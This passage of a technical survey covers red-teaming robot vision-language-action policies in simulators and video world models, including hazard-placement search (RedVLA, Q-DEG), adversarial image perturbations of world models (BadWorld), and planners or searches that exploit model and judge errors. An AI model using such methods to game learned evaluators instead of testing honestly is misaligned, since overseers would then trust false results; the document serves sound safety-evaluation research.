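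This division of labour assumes that the finished robot will have a working safety filter. The tests don't show what the policy would do with the bleach if the filter let the request through.

The critic selects for difficult scenes, so even a complete count of unsafe rollouts could not be used to estimate how often the robot would be dangerous in an ordinary kitchen. The Veo team published examples of unsafe behaviour but not how many scenes it generated or what share of them led to such behaviour.

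### From fixed lists to guided search

These methods differ in how hard they search for a failure. The simplest is a fixed sweep, in which the tester lists changes in advance and runs all of them. RoboART sweeps over twelve factors, and the Veo tests sweep over four kinds of change. The tester counts successes as well as failures, so they can compare failure rates between factors and between policies. But a sweep can't find a weakness that appears only under changes missing from the list.

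The published Veo safety procedure uses a stronger search, called generate-and-filter, in which one model proposes scenes and another discards the unsuitable ones. This can cover far more hazards than a person would list, but the procedure does not use the result of one rollout to choose the next scene. For example, if the gripper narrowly misses a hand, it does not try the same scene with the hand two centimetres closer. Majumdar and colleagues suggest a modest form of feedback for RoboART, in which the tester would add factors similar to those with poor predicted performance, but they leave this for future work.

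Optimisation uses earlier rollouts to choose the next scene. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this in LIBERO, a benchmark that runs in a physics simulator. It first runs the policy on an undisturbed task and records where the gripper travels, grasps and shakes back and forth. It then puts a hazard, such as a knife, in one of these regions and runs the policy again.

If the unsafe event does not happen, the program moves the hazard. For a collision, it finds the point $x^*$ where the gripper came closest to the hazard. For an unwanted grasp, it finds the nearest point where the gripper closed. It then moves the hazard from its current position $p_k$ towards that point:

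$$p_{k+1} = p_k + \alpha_k \frac{x^* - p_k}{\lVert x^* - p_k \rVert}$$

The step length $\alpha_k$ starts at one centimetre, and the hazard moves only horizontally. If the new position would make objects overlap or the scene collapse, the program halves the step and tries again. The search stops when the unsafe event occurs. Within ten rounds, it produced the chosen unsafe behaviour in 64.9% to 95.5% of trials, depending on the policy. It did consistently worse with the hazard at a random position.

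The team also tested similar hazards on a real Franka arm, with a knife on the target object and cups in the arm's path. It reports unsafe behaviour in more than 80% of trials, with ten trials per task. As with the Veo scenes, these rates come from situations arranged to provoke unsafe behaviour.

It is less certain that the robot could always have done the task safely. Zhang and colleagues check this for the hazard's first position, but then assume that a safe solution remains when they move only the hazard. In one group of scenes, all six policies failed the task in every trial. The team thinks the hazard drew the policies away from the task, but they would also have failed every trial if the hazard had blocked the task.

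This kind of search is much easier in a physics simulator than in a video world model. The simulator stores the position and shape of every object, so moving a knife by one centimetre and checking for overlap are simple calculations. In a video world model, the knife exists only as part of an image. Moving it requires a new image edit and new camera views, and either may change something else in the scene. If the policy then behaves differently, the tester can't be sure the knife's position caused the change.

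Another option is to leave the scene alone and search over the video model's random noise. Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *StressDream*, keep both the starting images and the robot's actions fixed. Different starting noise can then produce different endings. If an arm drops an open bag from a height, for example, the contents may spill in one video but not in another. The tester describes the unwanted event in words, and a vision-language model estimates whether the video shows it. The search adjusts the noise to raise the score

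$$C_{\text{sem}} = \log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})$$

where the two probabilities are for the model's answers to whether the event occurs. A second term keeps the noise statistically similar to the noise used in training. Without that term, in a test with a simulated car whose true behaviour was known, the search often showed crashes that could not have happened. Even with it, the search can only find events that the video model considers likely enough, and Seo and colleagues acknowledge that these need not be physically possible. The fixed actions also mean that the search tests whether a given movement could go wrong, not how the policy would react to a new scene.

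### When the edit causes the failure

The critics described above may miss edits that make a scene physically impossible. The three conditions for the Veo safety scenes concern hazards, requests and ambiguity, and none requires the scene to be physically possible. RoboART's critic compares the image with the requested edit, so it may accept a candle that matches the request but could not stand where it appears.

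Some image-editing methods try to prevent impossible placements. The prompt in *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) requires that the added distractors not move any existing object, that the arm stay visible and that the task remain achievable. A prompt can't enforce these requirements, so the tester still has to check the image. *Wh0* (2026), a method for generating videos of hands at work, guides the editor more directly. It draws a rectangle on the photograph where each new object should go, within the reachable workspace and away from the other rectangles. The rectangles do not appear in the final image.

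Scale is another problem, because a small cup near the camera can look the same as a large one further away. If the editor draws a teacup wider than the gripper can open, every grasp will fail, and the tester will record a weakness that the policy may not have. An obstacle drawn too small can hide a collision. *Wh0* places a human hand in the original photograph as a size reference. The hand could change the robot's behaviour in a policy test, so an ordinary object of known size would be a better reference.

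RoboART's edit for table height has a related weakness. It enlarges the part of the image that contains the table, which makes the objects look closer, but raising a real table would also change the angle from which the camera sees them. The lighting edits are also imperfect, because they change the colours without changing the shadows as real lamps would.

With several cameras, each image may look fine on its own but contradict the others. Majumdar and colleagues edited the overhead and wrist images separately, and they acknowledge that the added object's geometry does not match between the two. A policy that combines the views then gets conflicting information about where the object is. The Veo team instead generates the other views from the overhead image, so all the views depend on the same image. But an overhead image shows little of a teacup's height, so the model has to estimate it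 for the side view.

*Pose6DAug* (2026), which swaps objects in robot training data, instead builds a three-dimensional model of the new object and renders it for each camera, so all the views show the same shape in the same place. This requires calibrated cameras and a model of every new object, which brings back some of the work of setting up a physics simulator.

*Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026) keeps the image editor but gives it different instructions for each camera. For a wrist view, the editor may change only the gripper, the target and the area right next to them. It must not copy geometry from the head camera, and it must keep an object in the gripper behind the visible edges of the fingers. These rules address some common errors, but they don't guarantee that the views agree.

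Even a flawless edit can lead to a false result if the world model can't simulate the new object correctly. *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* (2025) describes unfamiliar distractors that warp or disappear as the rollout continues. In one case, the world model erased a safety-critical obstacle and predicted the wrong robot behaviour. If a glass vanishes before the arm reaches it, the video shows no collision and the tester misses the failure.

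*Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) compared its world model with a physics simulator. The world model underestimated success for actions from the policy that had supplied its training data and overestimated it for unfamiliar actions. A policy is likely to take unfamiliar actions in an edited scene, so a similar bias would hide some of the failures the tester is looking for.

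A control run can reveal part of the error that editing introduces. In the Veo tests, rollouts of ordinary scenes start from four real photographs, while rollouts of edited scenes start from one edited image and three generated views. A lower success rate in the edited scenes may come partly from the generated views. To check, the tester can generate the same three views from an unedited overhead photograph and run the policy with the original instruction. If the policy often fails in these runs but succeeds from the four real photographs, the generated views are causing failures that the tester would otherwise blame on the added object.

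## What a stronger search tends to find

A search through generated scenes keeps those in which the video shows a failure. The policy might really fail in such a scene, or the edited image, the world model or the judge might be wrong. The search selects scenes only by their final score, so it favours both kinds. Searching harder therefore turns up larger simulator errors as well as worse policy failures. Two illustrative calculations show how large this effect can be.

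### How many reported failures are real

Suppose a tester runs a policy in 1,000 generated scenes, and the policy would fail on the real robot in 100 of them. The world model shows 60% of those failures and also shows false failures in 15% of the other 900 scenes. The tester then has 195 reported failures, 60 real and 135 false, so only about 31% are real. The tester also misses the other 40 real failures.

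In the notation of the earlier calculation for apparent successes, where $f$ is the policy's real failure rate, $m$ the share of real failures missed and $r$ the share of real successes shown correctly,

$$P(\text{real failure} \mid \text{video shows failure}) = \frac{f(1-m)}{f(1-m) + (1-f)(1-r)}$$

The example has $f = 0.1$, $m = 0.4$ and $r = 0.85$. With the same world model, 80% of the reported failures would be real for a weak policy that fails in half of all scenes, but only about 8% for a strong policy that fails in 2% of scenes. So a simulator that worked well for an early policy can produce mostly false alarms after the policy improves.

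Running 10,000 scenes of the same kind does not change the 31%. That share can change if the tester ranks the scenes and looks only at the worst, or lets an optimiser use each score to choose the next scene.

### Why the worst score is partly error

For the second illustration, give each scene a score $S = R + E$. Here $R$ is how severe the policy's real behaviour would be, relative to the average scene, and $E$ is the model's error. If both follow normal distributions with mean zero and are independent, the expected real severity of a scene with score $s$ is

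$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid S = s] = s \cdot \frac{\sigma_R^2}{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

where $\sigma_R^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$ are the variances of the two parts. If the variances are equal, half of any extreme score is error. With both standard deviations at 1, the highest of 10 scores averages about 2.2, of which 1.1 is real. The highest of 1,000 averages 4.6, of which 2.3 is real. The longer search does find a worse failure, but it also overstates that failure by twice as much. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the same formula for choosing the best-scoring of several candidate changes, and identifies the effect as the optimizer's curse, which Smith and Winkler described in 2006.

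The share stays at one half only because both distributions are normal. Suppose instead that the model breaks down in 1% of scenes, and that the error in those scenes has a standard deviation of 5 rather than 1. On average, a score of 3 is still about 49% real, but a score of 5 is 28% real and a score of 8 is only 4% real, because scores that high almost always come from breakdowns. Video models do break down like this when objects vanish or appear from nowhere, so this case is probably more realistic. If real severity had more extreme values than the error, the highest scores would be mostly real.

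The assumption that errors average to zero is also doubtful, given the optimism bias that Yang and colleagues measured. If a model erred only towards success, every failure in its videos would be real, however hard the tester searched. The selection argument would then not hold, although the model would still miss other failures. Testers can see how far a given model is from this case by replaying known successes in it.

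Part of a world model's error depends on the random noise from which the video starts, and the tester can average that part out by running the scene several times. Errors that recur in every run remain, and they are most likely where training data is sparse, which is also where a search for unusual scenes tends to go. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model that is accurate on average but predicts a large benefit from its top-ranked option, when the real benefit is zero.

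*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a more general result about using a world model to compare policies. It calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the true order is the reverse. For large sets of policies, the paper proves that a model avoids such reversals only if it ranks all the policies correctly or gives them all the same value. The proof shows that reversals exist but not how often a search will find one, and it covers a choice among policies rather than scenes. Experiments are needed to measure how much harm a longer search does.

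### Plans that work only in the model

The most direct measurements come from planning. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) studies latent world models, which predict a compact numerical code for each future image instead of the image itself. A planner uses such a model to search for actions whose predicted ending is close to a goal image. The distance between the two is called the predicted cost.

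Their main planner, the cross-entropy method, samples 300 action sequences and keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost. It then samples 300 new sequences similar to those 30, and repeats this for 30 iterations. After each iteration, the team ran the current plan in the task's own simulator, which stood in for the real world. Wall and TwoRoom require moving through a door between two rooms, and in Cube a robot arm moves a cube. The last column of the table gives the result with the team's proposed correction.

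| Task | World model | Best success rate during the search | Success rate after 30 iterations | After 30 iterations, with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM | 56% | 39% | 76% |
| Cube | LeWM | 68% | 64% | 79% |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | 80% | 77% | 81% |

On Wall, success peaked after 11 iterations and fell to 28% when the search ran for 60, while the predicted cost kept dropping. The planner solved 122 of the 148 problems at some iteration, but its final plan failed on 64 of those. In one example, the model predicts that the final plan reaches the goal, but in the simulator the agent ends up on the wrong side of the wall.

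The team also measured something close to the share in the second illustration. On Wall, an average of 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidate plans carried over to their true costs at iteration 10, but only 44% did at iteration 20. In the simple normal case, this share stays constant. One likely reason for the drop is that the surviving candidates are about equally good by iteration 20, so the model's errors make up more of the remaining differences in predicted cost.

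The effect is far from universal. In seven of 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8% of them, including two combinations where it failed on none.

Much of the damage on Wall also came from one fault in the training data. The agent moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the recorded positions. The model learned both rates and underestimated by half how far an action would move the agent, and the planner exploited this with oversized actions. After Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, the share of solved problems that the planner later lost fell from 52% to 5%. The faulty model's validation error was normal, so a standard accuracy check would not have revealed the problem.

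Keeping all actions within the range of the training data lowered the share of lost problems on Wall from 52% to 37%, but left it at 16% on Cube. Scores computed from the predicted states were also weak at separating failed plans from successful ones. The best reached 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The planner had already selected plans whose predictions looked right, and a hallucination detector that judges only the generated frames may have the same difficulty.

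The correction, called a round-trip check, compares the planned actions with the movement in the model's own prediction. These models predict one state for every five actions. A small network $g$ takes two consecutive predicted states, $\hat{z}_t$ and $\hat{z}_{t+1}$, and estimates the sum of the five actions between them. If $s(a_t)$ is the sum that the plan contains, the mismatch over $H$ blocks is

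$$r(a) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \lVert g(\hat{z}_t, \hat{z}_{t+1}) - s(a_t) \rVert^2$$

The planner adds a multiple of this mismatch to the predicted cost. The network estimates the sum of the five actions rather than each action, because many different sequences lead from one state to the same next state. The check increases planning time by 0.2% to 3.1%. It did not significantly improve the six planners that rarely lost a solution.

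A tester could apply the same idea to a video rollout by estimating the arm's movement from the generated frames and comparing it with the commands. This would catch a generated arm that doesn't follow the commands, but it would miss errors in the objects, which video models reproduce less well than arms.

### Searching for the world model's own errors

In planning, the search finds a world model's errors by accident, whereas *Where World Models Break* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) searches for them deliberately. It looks for ordinary starting conditions under which the model predicts badly, using a simulator to supply the true outcome. The main test is PushT, a simulated task in which a disc pushes a T-shaped block to a goal. The search can change only the starting positions of the disc and the block and the position of the goal, so every candidate is a legal layout. The largest test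 has 12,016 layouts.

BasinLens scores a layout by running it with eight random seeds and averaging the four largest prediction errors. A statistical model uses the scores so far to estimate the score of every untested layout and the uncertainty of each estimate. BasinLens selects candidates with a high estimate or high uncertainty and adds variants of the highest-scoring layouts found so far, each with one coordinate changed. It then tests the most promising candidate.

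In PushT, a guided search is much better than random sampling at finding a world model's faults. With 64 layouts per run, BasinLens found at least one layout with an error above a fixed threshold in 54.7% of runs, compared with 10.9% for random search. A standard optimiser that uses only the statistical model reached 40.6%, and its difference from BasinLens could be due to chance ($p = 0.061$). On four tests with Atari games, random search or a standard optimiser did best.

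A search that keeps the highest of many noisy scores will overstate them, so the team reran selected layouts with new seeds. In a smaller set of 576 layouts, the 24 selected by BasinLens had an average error of 1.311 in the rerun, compared with 1.186 for the task's default layout. Layouts selected by random search averaged 1.292, so by this measure BasinLens found layouts with only slightly higher error than random search did. The selections differ in number and the team treats the figures as descriptive, but they suggest that some of BasinLens's advantage during the search was luck.

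Neighbouring layouts provide stronger evidence that the errors are systematic. In a set of 3,510 layouts, the team took the eight worst and changed one coordinate at a time by a single grid step. The average error in these neighbourhoods was 1.252, compared with 0.608 around layouts with middling scores and 0.546 around random ones. The difference was smaller with a second set of seeds, at 0.997 compared with about 0.65 for both comparison groups. The model's errors cover whole regions of similar scenes. If a tester sees an apparent failure again after changing the noise or moving an object slightly, it wasn't a fluke, but it could still be an error of the world model.

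Some of these errors would look like policy failures to a tester who had only the video. In 92 of 900 layouts of the Wall task (10%), the agent passes through the opening in the simulator, but the predicted video shows it staying on its original side. The team chose these layouts as promising places to look for errors, so the 10% is not a general error rate.

However, a large prediction error need not lead to a bad decision. The same team compared a controller that chose its actions using the world model with one that used the true simulator. On a scale where 1 is the whole distance to the goal, relying on the model lost 0.443 of progress from the starting conditions with the largest errors, 0.471 from those with middling errors and 0.328 from random ones. The loss was therefore not greatest where the predictions were worst, although a test with only four starting conditions per group cannot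 show that the errors are harmless. In a policy test, an error in the background may likewise not change whether the robot is judged to have succeeded.

### Optimising the scene itself

In scene optimisation, unlike in both kinds of search above, the tester holds the policy fixed and changes its surroundings. A search of the literature from 2026 found no study that does this inside a video world model to make a robot policy fail. The existing work optimises scenes in physics simulators. *RedVLA*, for example, moves hazards towards the gripper's path.

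The most developed example is Q-DEG, from *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tests it on three VLA policies in the LIBERO simulator. Q-DEG varies 25 numbers that set object positions, the camera, the light and colours. A separate program corrects layouts that contradict the instruction. For example, if the task is to pick up "the bowl next to the plate", the program moves a bowl back beside the plate.

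Q-DEG runs the policy four times in each scene. It rewards scenes with a high failure rate and scenes that produce unusual activity inside the policy's network, which keeps the search from returning many versions of one failure. *FATE-VLA* (2026) similarly scores each candidate scene on both its predicted chance of failure and its distance from scenes already tested.

If the policy fails all four runs in a scene, Q-DEG sets that scene's failure rate to zero, so the search favours scenes in which the policy sometimes succeeds. A success proves that the task is possible in that scene, at least in the simulator. Q-DEG found hundreds of such scenes within 3,200 runs per policy. The policy π0.5 succeeded in 98.4% of the standard tasks but in 38% of runs in a held-out sample of these scenes. The paper's real-robot trials tested policies that the team had retrained on the successful runs, so those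 trials do not show whether the original failures would occur on hardware.

The same rule would be weaker in a video world model. A generated success may itself be an error, so one success in four runs would not prove that the task is possible. A search that is free to alter pixels could also produce an apparent failure without any physical change to the scene. *BadWorld* (2026) made barely visible changes to the starting images of visual world models, and the generated scenes then lost their structure or stopped following the controls. Limiting the search to named changes, such as the position of a cup, would reduce this risk, although BasinLens found large errors with legal layouts alone.

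The closest work inside a video world model is *StressDream*. It keeps the scene and the robot's actions fixed and searches over the model's starting noise. Seo and colleagues recorded 100 failures by a real robot arm, in tasks such as pouring coffee beans and stacking blocks, and gave the model the starting images and actions. Their search raised the share of these failures that appeared in the model's videos from 54% to 94%. When a model tends to generate successes, a stronger search can find real failures that a single video would miss.

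That figure covers only recordings that ended in failure. The search also produced failures for some recordings where the robot had succeeded. Seo and colleagues argue that many of these attempts were risky and succeeded by luck. That is plausible for an open bag held high above a table, but a single recording isn't enough to confirm it. They also warn that the search may raise the vision-language model's score without meaningfully changing the video, so a stronger search can also exploit the judge's errors.

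The search could not produce every failure the team asked for. A driving model with no training on collisions did not generate any, even when the search targeted them, and the robot model did not generate beans spilling from a closed bag.

These results support the selection argument but do not show how strong the effect would be for robot policies in generated scenes. The planner on Wall compared 9,000 action sequences per problem and could choose any movement that exploited the model's error. The effect could be weaker in a scene search, which can influence the actions only through the policy's response and would probably try far fewer candidates. It could also be stronger, because the scenes may be less familiar to the model than the layouts in these small simulated tasks, and errors in a closed loop affect the policy's next actions.

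A tester could measure the effect by adapting Tian and colleagues' method, which executes the result at every stage of the search. The tester would save the apparent failures from each round of a scene search, then rebuild a random sample of those scenes from an early round and another from the last round, and run the real robot in them. If the robot fails in 12 of 20 early scenes but only 5 of 20 late ones, the longer search is mainly finding simulator errors.

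## Telling a policy failure from a fault in the generated video

Rebuilding a scene for a robot trial takes much longer than generating another video, so a tester needs to sort the apparent failures before trying any of them on a real robot. Watching closely reveals some faults in a generated video, but others leave no visible trace, and for those the tester has to rely on the recorded commands, repeated runs and automatic warnings.

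### Faults that a viewer can see

Objects can appear from nowhere in a generated video, as one did in the faulty Veo rollout that Choromanski and colleagues published. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) shows a video in which a robot picks up a carrot that was never in the scene. In another video, as the robot tries to pick up a pot, a green object forms inside the gripper and then changes shape and colour. An invented object can make a missed grasp look like a success, or give the policy something new to reach for.

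Objects can also vanish or merge. If two blocks touch and become one, the robot can no longer stack them, and a judge will record a failure that the policy could not have avoided. Motion without contact is easier to overlook. A cup may start to slide before the fingers reach it, and the gap may be visible in only one camera view. The views can also disagree, for example when the overhead camera shows a brush in the gripper and the wrist camera shows the gripper empty.

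Sometimes a video model generates the wrong robot. In *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling*, Alzayer, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave video models the arm's movement as a drawn skeleton or a marker at the gripper. When the real robot had an unfamiliar gripper, these models tended to generate the robot from their training data instead. A failed grasp in such a video is poor evidence about how the real gripper would perform.

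Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, sort faults by the part of the world model that causes them. The encoder and decoder, which compress and restore images, may replace an unfamiliar scene with a familiar one before anything moves. In a maze, for instance, the agent and goal stay in place but the walls come from a different maze in the training data. The prediction step may produce a smooth video that barely depends on the robot's actions. Over a long rollout, the model may also generate impossible events, such as a Pong ball jumping back into play after a point.

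### A plausible video with the wrong outcome

A video can be wrong without any visible glitch. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, allow for this in the scale they use to compare closed-loop rollouts with real runs:

| | Video looks physically right | Video has visible flaws |
|---|---|---|
| **Same outcome as the real run** | 3 | 2 |
| **Different outcome** | 1 | 0 |

A rollout that scores 1 is the hardest to detect. The arm follows its commands and the objects keep their shape, but the cup stays on the table when the real robot would have lifted it. The annotators could identify such cases because they could compare the video with the real run. A newly generated scene has no real run, so watching the video more carefully does not help.

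A tester can still check whether the world model is ignoring the actions. Hansen and Wang shuffle the actions among recordings and measure how much the prediction error rises. If it rises by less than 10%, they count the actions as ignored. That test needs the true next frames, but a cruder one does not. The tester goes back to the frame before a cup slipped and gives the world model a different chunk of actions, in which the fingers close around the middle of the cup instead of its rim. If the cup slips in exactly the same way, the slip probably has little to do with the policy's grasp.

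### Confidence maps and hallucination scores

C3, the method that Mei and colleagues published in December 2025, adds a small network called a probe to the video model. The probe takes the video model's internal features and estimates, for each small piece of the compressed video, the probability that the piece is accurate. Let $\hat{x}$ be the generated value, $x^*$ the value from the real video and $\varepsilon$ the tolerated error. The training label $y$ is 1 if $|\hat{x} - x^*| \le \varepsilon$ and 0 otherwise. One version of the probe minimizes the Brier score,

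$$\mathrm{BS} = \mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{q} - y)^2\right]$$

where $\hat{q}$ is the predicted confidence. This is a proper scoring rule, which means that the true probability gives the lowest expected penalty. If 70% of similar pieces turn out to be accurate, the best value for $\hat{q}$ is 0.7. The method then converts the confidence values into a heat map over the video, with doubtful areas in red. In the pot example, the red area covers the invented green object.

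To measure calibration, the team groups the pieces by predicted confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its pieces that were accurate. On 83 test recordings from DROID, a large collection of robot recordings, the average gap was 0.073 and the largest was 0.174. The team also recorded 50 runs on a real WidowX arm under unfamiliar conditions, ten each for changes in background, lighting, clutter, target object and gripper. Calibration held up fairly well in these runs, with an average gap of 0.100 and a largest gap of 0.171. However, the method's theoretical guarantee covers only the training distribution, and a failure search may reach stranger scenes than those in the 50 runs.

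A well-calibrated map can still fail to pick out the faults. A probe that gave every piece the same confidence, equal to the overall share of accurate pieces, would be perfectly calibrated but useless to a tester. The correlation between confidence and error is a better guide, and for C3 it is weak. On the Bridge dataset it was −0.37 for a version with one fixed tolerance and −0.17 for the version that lets the user choose the tolerance. The map also marks areas hidden behind the arm, where doubt is reasonable but nothing has gone wrong. A red patch is a good reason to look at those frames again, but by itself it is weak evidence of a hallucination.

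*ConfAL-WM* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) adapted the C3 probe to another world model to choose its training data. In a test on simulated tasks, predicted risk and error had a rank correlation of 0.54 for individual patches and about 0.6 for whole frames and episodes. The probe was less precise within a frame, where the 5% of patches with the highest predicted risk and the 5% with the largest errors had only about a quarter of their patches in common. The training and test recordings came from the same simulated dataset, so these figures do not show how the probe would perform in an unfamiliar scene.

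*HaWMPO*, published in September 2026, instead scores a whole chunk of video. The detector by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, takes eight generated frames, the actions that produced them, the current image and the first image of the rollout. For training, the team generated video from recorded actions and compared it with what the cameras had recorded. The target score is

$$h^* = 1 - \tfrac{1}{4}\left(q_{\text{features}} + q_{\text{depth}} + q_{\text{motion}} + q_{\text{image}}\right)$$

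Each $q$ runs from 0 to 1. The first three measure how well the generated frames match the recorded ones in visual features, depth and movement, and the last measures image quality. A higher $h^*$ means a less faithful chunk. The detector needs the recorded frames only during training, so it can score new rollouts without them.

The team tested it on 50 chunks from the simulated benchmark LIBERO, 18 of which people had labelled as hallucinated. The area under the ROC curve was 0.94 (95% interval 0.86 to 0.99), meaning that the hallucinated chunk got the higher score in 540 of the 576 possible pairs of one hallucinated and one faithful chunk. Scoring chunks by poor image quality alone gave an area of 0.31, which is worse than chance, so the hallucinated chunks tended to look better than the faithful ones. A tester who discards blurry videos could therefore end up with a higher share of hallucinated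 ones. Image quality still makes up a quarter of the training target, which is odd given this result.

These are the strongest published results among the three methods when measured against human labels, but they come from a small test on familiar tasks. Extending the detector to edited scenes would require real recordings of those scenes, which the tester usually lacks. Chen and colleagues also warn that their hand-designed target may miss some kinds of hallucination.

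A detector must also not treat a robot's failure as evidence of a faulty video, or it will discard the failures the tester is looking for. Chen and colleagues trained their detector on both successful and failed runs, apparently for this reason, and they note that "task failure alone does not imply hallucination". A tester can check for this bias by running the detector on faithful videos of known failures and known successes and comparing the scores.

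The same team uses the score to train policies by multiplying a chunk's reward by $1 - \alpha H$, where $H$ is the hallucination score and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. This lowers the reward for invented successes but does not correct invented failures, whose reward is already close to zero. A failure search would have to discount the failure score instead. If the detector gave high hallucination scores to everything unfamiliar, that discount would push the search back towards ordinary scenes.

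Some warnings need no extra training. Hansen and Wang decode a predicted code $\hat{z}$ into an image, encode the image again and measure the difference:

$$u_r = \lVert \hat{z} - \mathrm{Encode}(\mathrm{Decode}(\hat{z})) \rVert$$

A corrupted scene tends to change during the round trip. Hansen and Wang also measure how much the prediction changes while the model removes noise, and how much it varies between random seeds. After they adjusted for the amount of motion, all three signals had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with rollout error on held-out sequences from 200 simulated tasks. On ten tasks outside the training data, the round-trip signal averaged 3.86, and it fell to about 1 after they fine-tuned the model on those tasks. So the signal responds to unfamiliar scenes. But the model has only 350 million parameters, and Hansen and Wang leave open whether the results hold for larger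 models or real robot data.

### How reliable the judge is

People gave each Veo rollout one of two labels, with no option for a video too faulty to judge, so they had to choose one even when an object vanished. Automatic judges often have the same limitation. *World-Gymnast* (2026), which trains policies inside a world model, uses the vision-language model GPT-4o to score each video 0 or 1, with a warning in the prompt that the video may contain artefacts.

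*WorldArena* (2026), a benchmark for world models, instructs its judge to tolerate deformed objects and shifts in colour. That is sensible for a colour shift, but a deformed cup may be why the grasp failed. The judge also compares the final frames with those of a real reference run, which a tester does not have for a new scene.

*OSCAR* (2026), another robot world model, includes a more useful check of its judge. GPT-5 classified 100 real robot videos, half of them successes, and agreed with the human label on 78. It recognized 45 of the 50 failures but only 33 of the 50 successes, so 17 of the 62 videos it marked as failures were successes. For a policy that succeeds in 90% of its runs, the same error rates would give about 40 reported failures per 100 runs, of which about 31 would be successes the judge had mislabeled, even if every video were perfect. In *WorldGym*, Quevedo and colleagues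 also found that GPT-4o rarely mistook a real failure for a success. But the judge in *RoboWorld* was too lenient, so a tester can't assume that automatic judges all err in the same direction.

For *GigaWorld-1*, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a vision-language model to score videos on their scale from 0 to 3. On more than 5,000 videos, it gave the same score as people 87.8% of the time and came within one point 99.2% of the time. A one-point difference can still be serious, because a 2 means the outcome is right and a 1 means it is wrong. The weighted kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.73.

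In the same study, another vision-language model's ratings of contact, friction and inertia had a correlation of −0.11 with the human scores across the world models in a public competition. Ratings of whether the rollout followed the instruction had a correlation of 0.84. This suggests that a tester can trust a vision-language model more about which object the robot went for than about whether a slip was physically possible.

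### An order of checks for one video

No single warning settles where a failure came from. The following order starts with cheap checks that can rule a video out early:

1. Inspect the edited starting image in every camera view. Each new object should have a possible size, rest on something and appear in the same place in all views. Then encode and decode the image without running the policy. If an object changes, the world model has altered the scene before the robot moves.
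2. Step through the video and mark the first implausible frame in any view.
3. Find the decisive action, meaning the chunk of commands that committed the robot to the failure. Check whether the policy chose it before the first implausible frame.
4. Run the scene again several times with new random seeds.
5. Check the confidence map or hallucination score for the frames before the decisive action, especially around the objects involved.
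6. Discard the video, hold it or send the scene to hardware.

The third check depends on the last image the policy received before it chose the chunk. Suppose the policy outputs one-second chunks and commits to the wrong object at two seconds. A mug that dissolves at 1.8 seconds could have caused that choice, but one that dissolves at 2.4 seconds could not, even though the robot is still carrying out the chunk.

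Rerunning the video model with new seeds is more informative when the results differ. If the glass falls in two runs out of five, the outcome depends on the model's noise, and the tester knows to be careful. Matching results are much weaker evidence. In *CaliBench*, Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026) gave six video models scenes with known odds, such as a die roll, and generated 32 videos per scene from each model. For most combinations of model and scene, the results differed significantly from the known odds, with too many videos showing the same few outcomes. In the most extreme case, Veo 3.1 showed the same face of the die every time. These models followed text prompts rather than robot commands, but an action-conditioned model could also show a slip in every run when it would happen only occasionally in reality.

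The tester should discard a video if the starting scene is impossible, or if a fault appeared before the decisive action and could have influenced it. The tester should then leave the run out of the results, because counting it as a success would be as unfounded as counting it as a failure. The scene may still be worth retrying with a corrected image.

A failure is worth holding for later if it depends on contact, changes between seeds or occurs where the model's confidence is low. The tester can return to it with a better simulator or after finding similar failures. A scene should go to hardware if the images before the decisive action were plausible and the action recurs in new runs. Greater possible harm may also justify a trial on weaker evidence. For example, if a held video shows the gripper hitting a hand, a trial with a dummy hand may be worthwhile on less evidence than the tester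 would need for a dropped sponge.

### The brush and the banana

In the Veo scene described earlier, the policy should have put the added pink brush in a bowl but went towards a banana instead.

The tester first checks that the brush has a handle the gripper could hold, and that the three generated views show the brush in the same place as the edited overhead image does. If the brush is missing from a wrist view or looks like a pink smear, the policy may have had no recognizable brush to reach for. The banana should also look the same as in the original photograph.

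Next, the tester looks for the decisive action, here the first chunk that moves an arm towards the banana. The commands give the arm's intended path as numbers, so the tester can compare it with the positions of the two objects without relying on the generated video. If the rollout's first chunk already heads for the banana, the policy chose it from the starting images alone, so neither a later hallucination nor the video model's random seed can have affected the choice. Only the edited image, the generated side and wrist views, or the policy could be responsible.

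If the arm turns towards the banana in a later chunk, the tester has to check the frames leading up to the turn. If the brush fades or merges with the bowl in those frames, that would be a good reason to discard the run. If the frames look sound, the tester can rerun the generation with new seeds to see whether the turn recurs, and use a confidence map to check whether the area around the brush was unreliable at that point.

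If the error repeats, the tester can swap the brush and banana in the edited image to check whether the policy is biased toward one side of the table. The tester can also replace the brush with a familiar object. If the policy then follows the instruction, the unfamiliar brush is probably the problem, which would fit the pattern Choromanski and colleagues saw in many of their policy's failures with new objects.

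If the failure still appears after these checks, it is worth testing on the real robot, since a brush, a banana and a bowl are cheap and harmless. When the error is in the first chunk, the tester can start without moving the robot: put a real brush on the table, photograph the scene with all four cameras and have the policy predict one chunk. If that chunk would also move the robot toward the banana, the image editor and the video model are ruled out as causes. A full trial is still needed to see whether the policy corrects the error as the robot moves.

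A slipped grasp is harder to trust. Suppose the policy does reach for the brush and the fingers close around the handle, but the brush slides out. The policy chose where and how to close the gripper, but the video model generated the slip. Whether a real brush would slip depends on its weight, the friction of the handle and the force of the fingers, and the starting image shows none of these directly. The gripper may also hide the point of contact, and the replay tests showed that video models are less accurate for objects than for arms.

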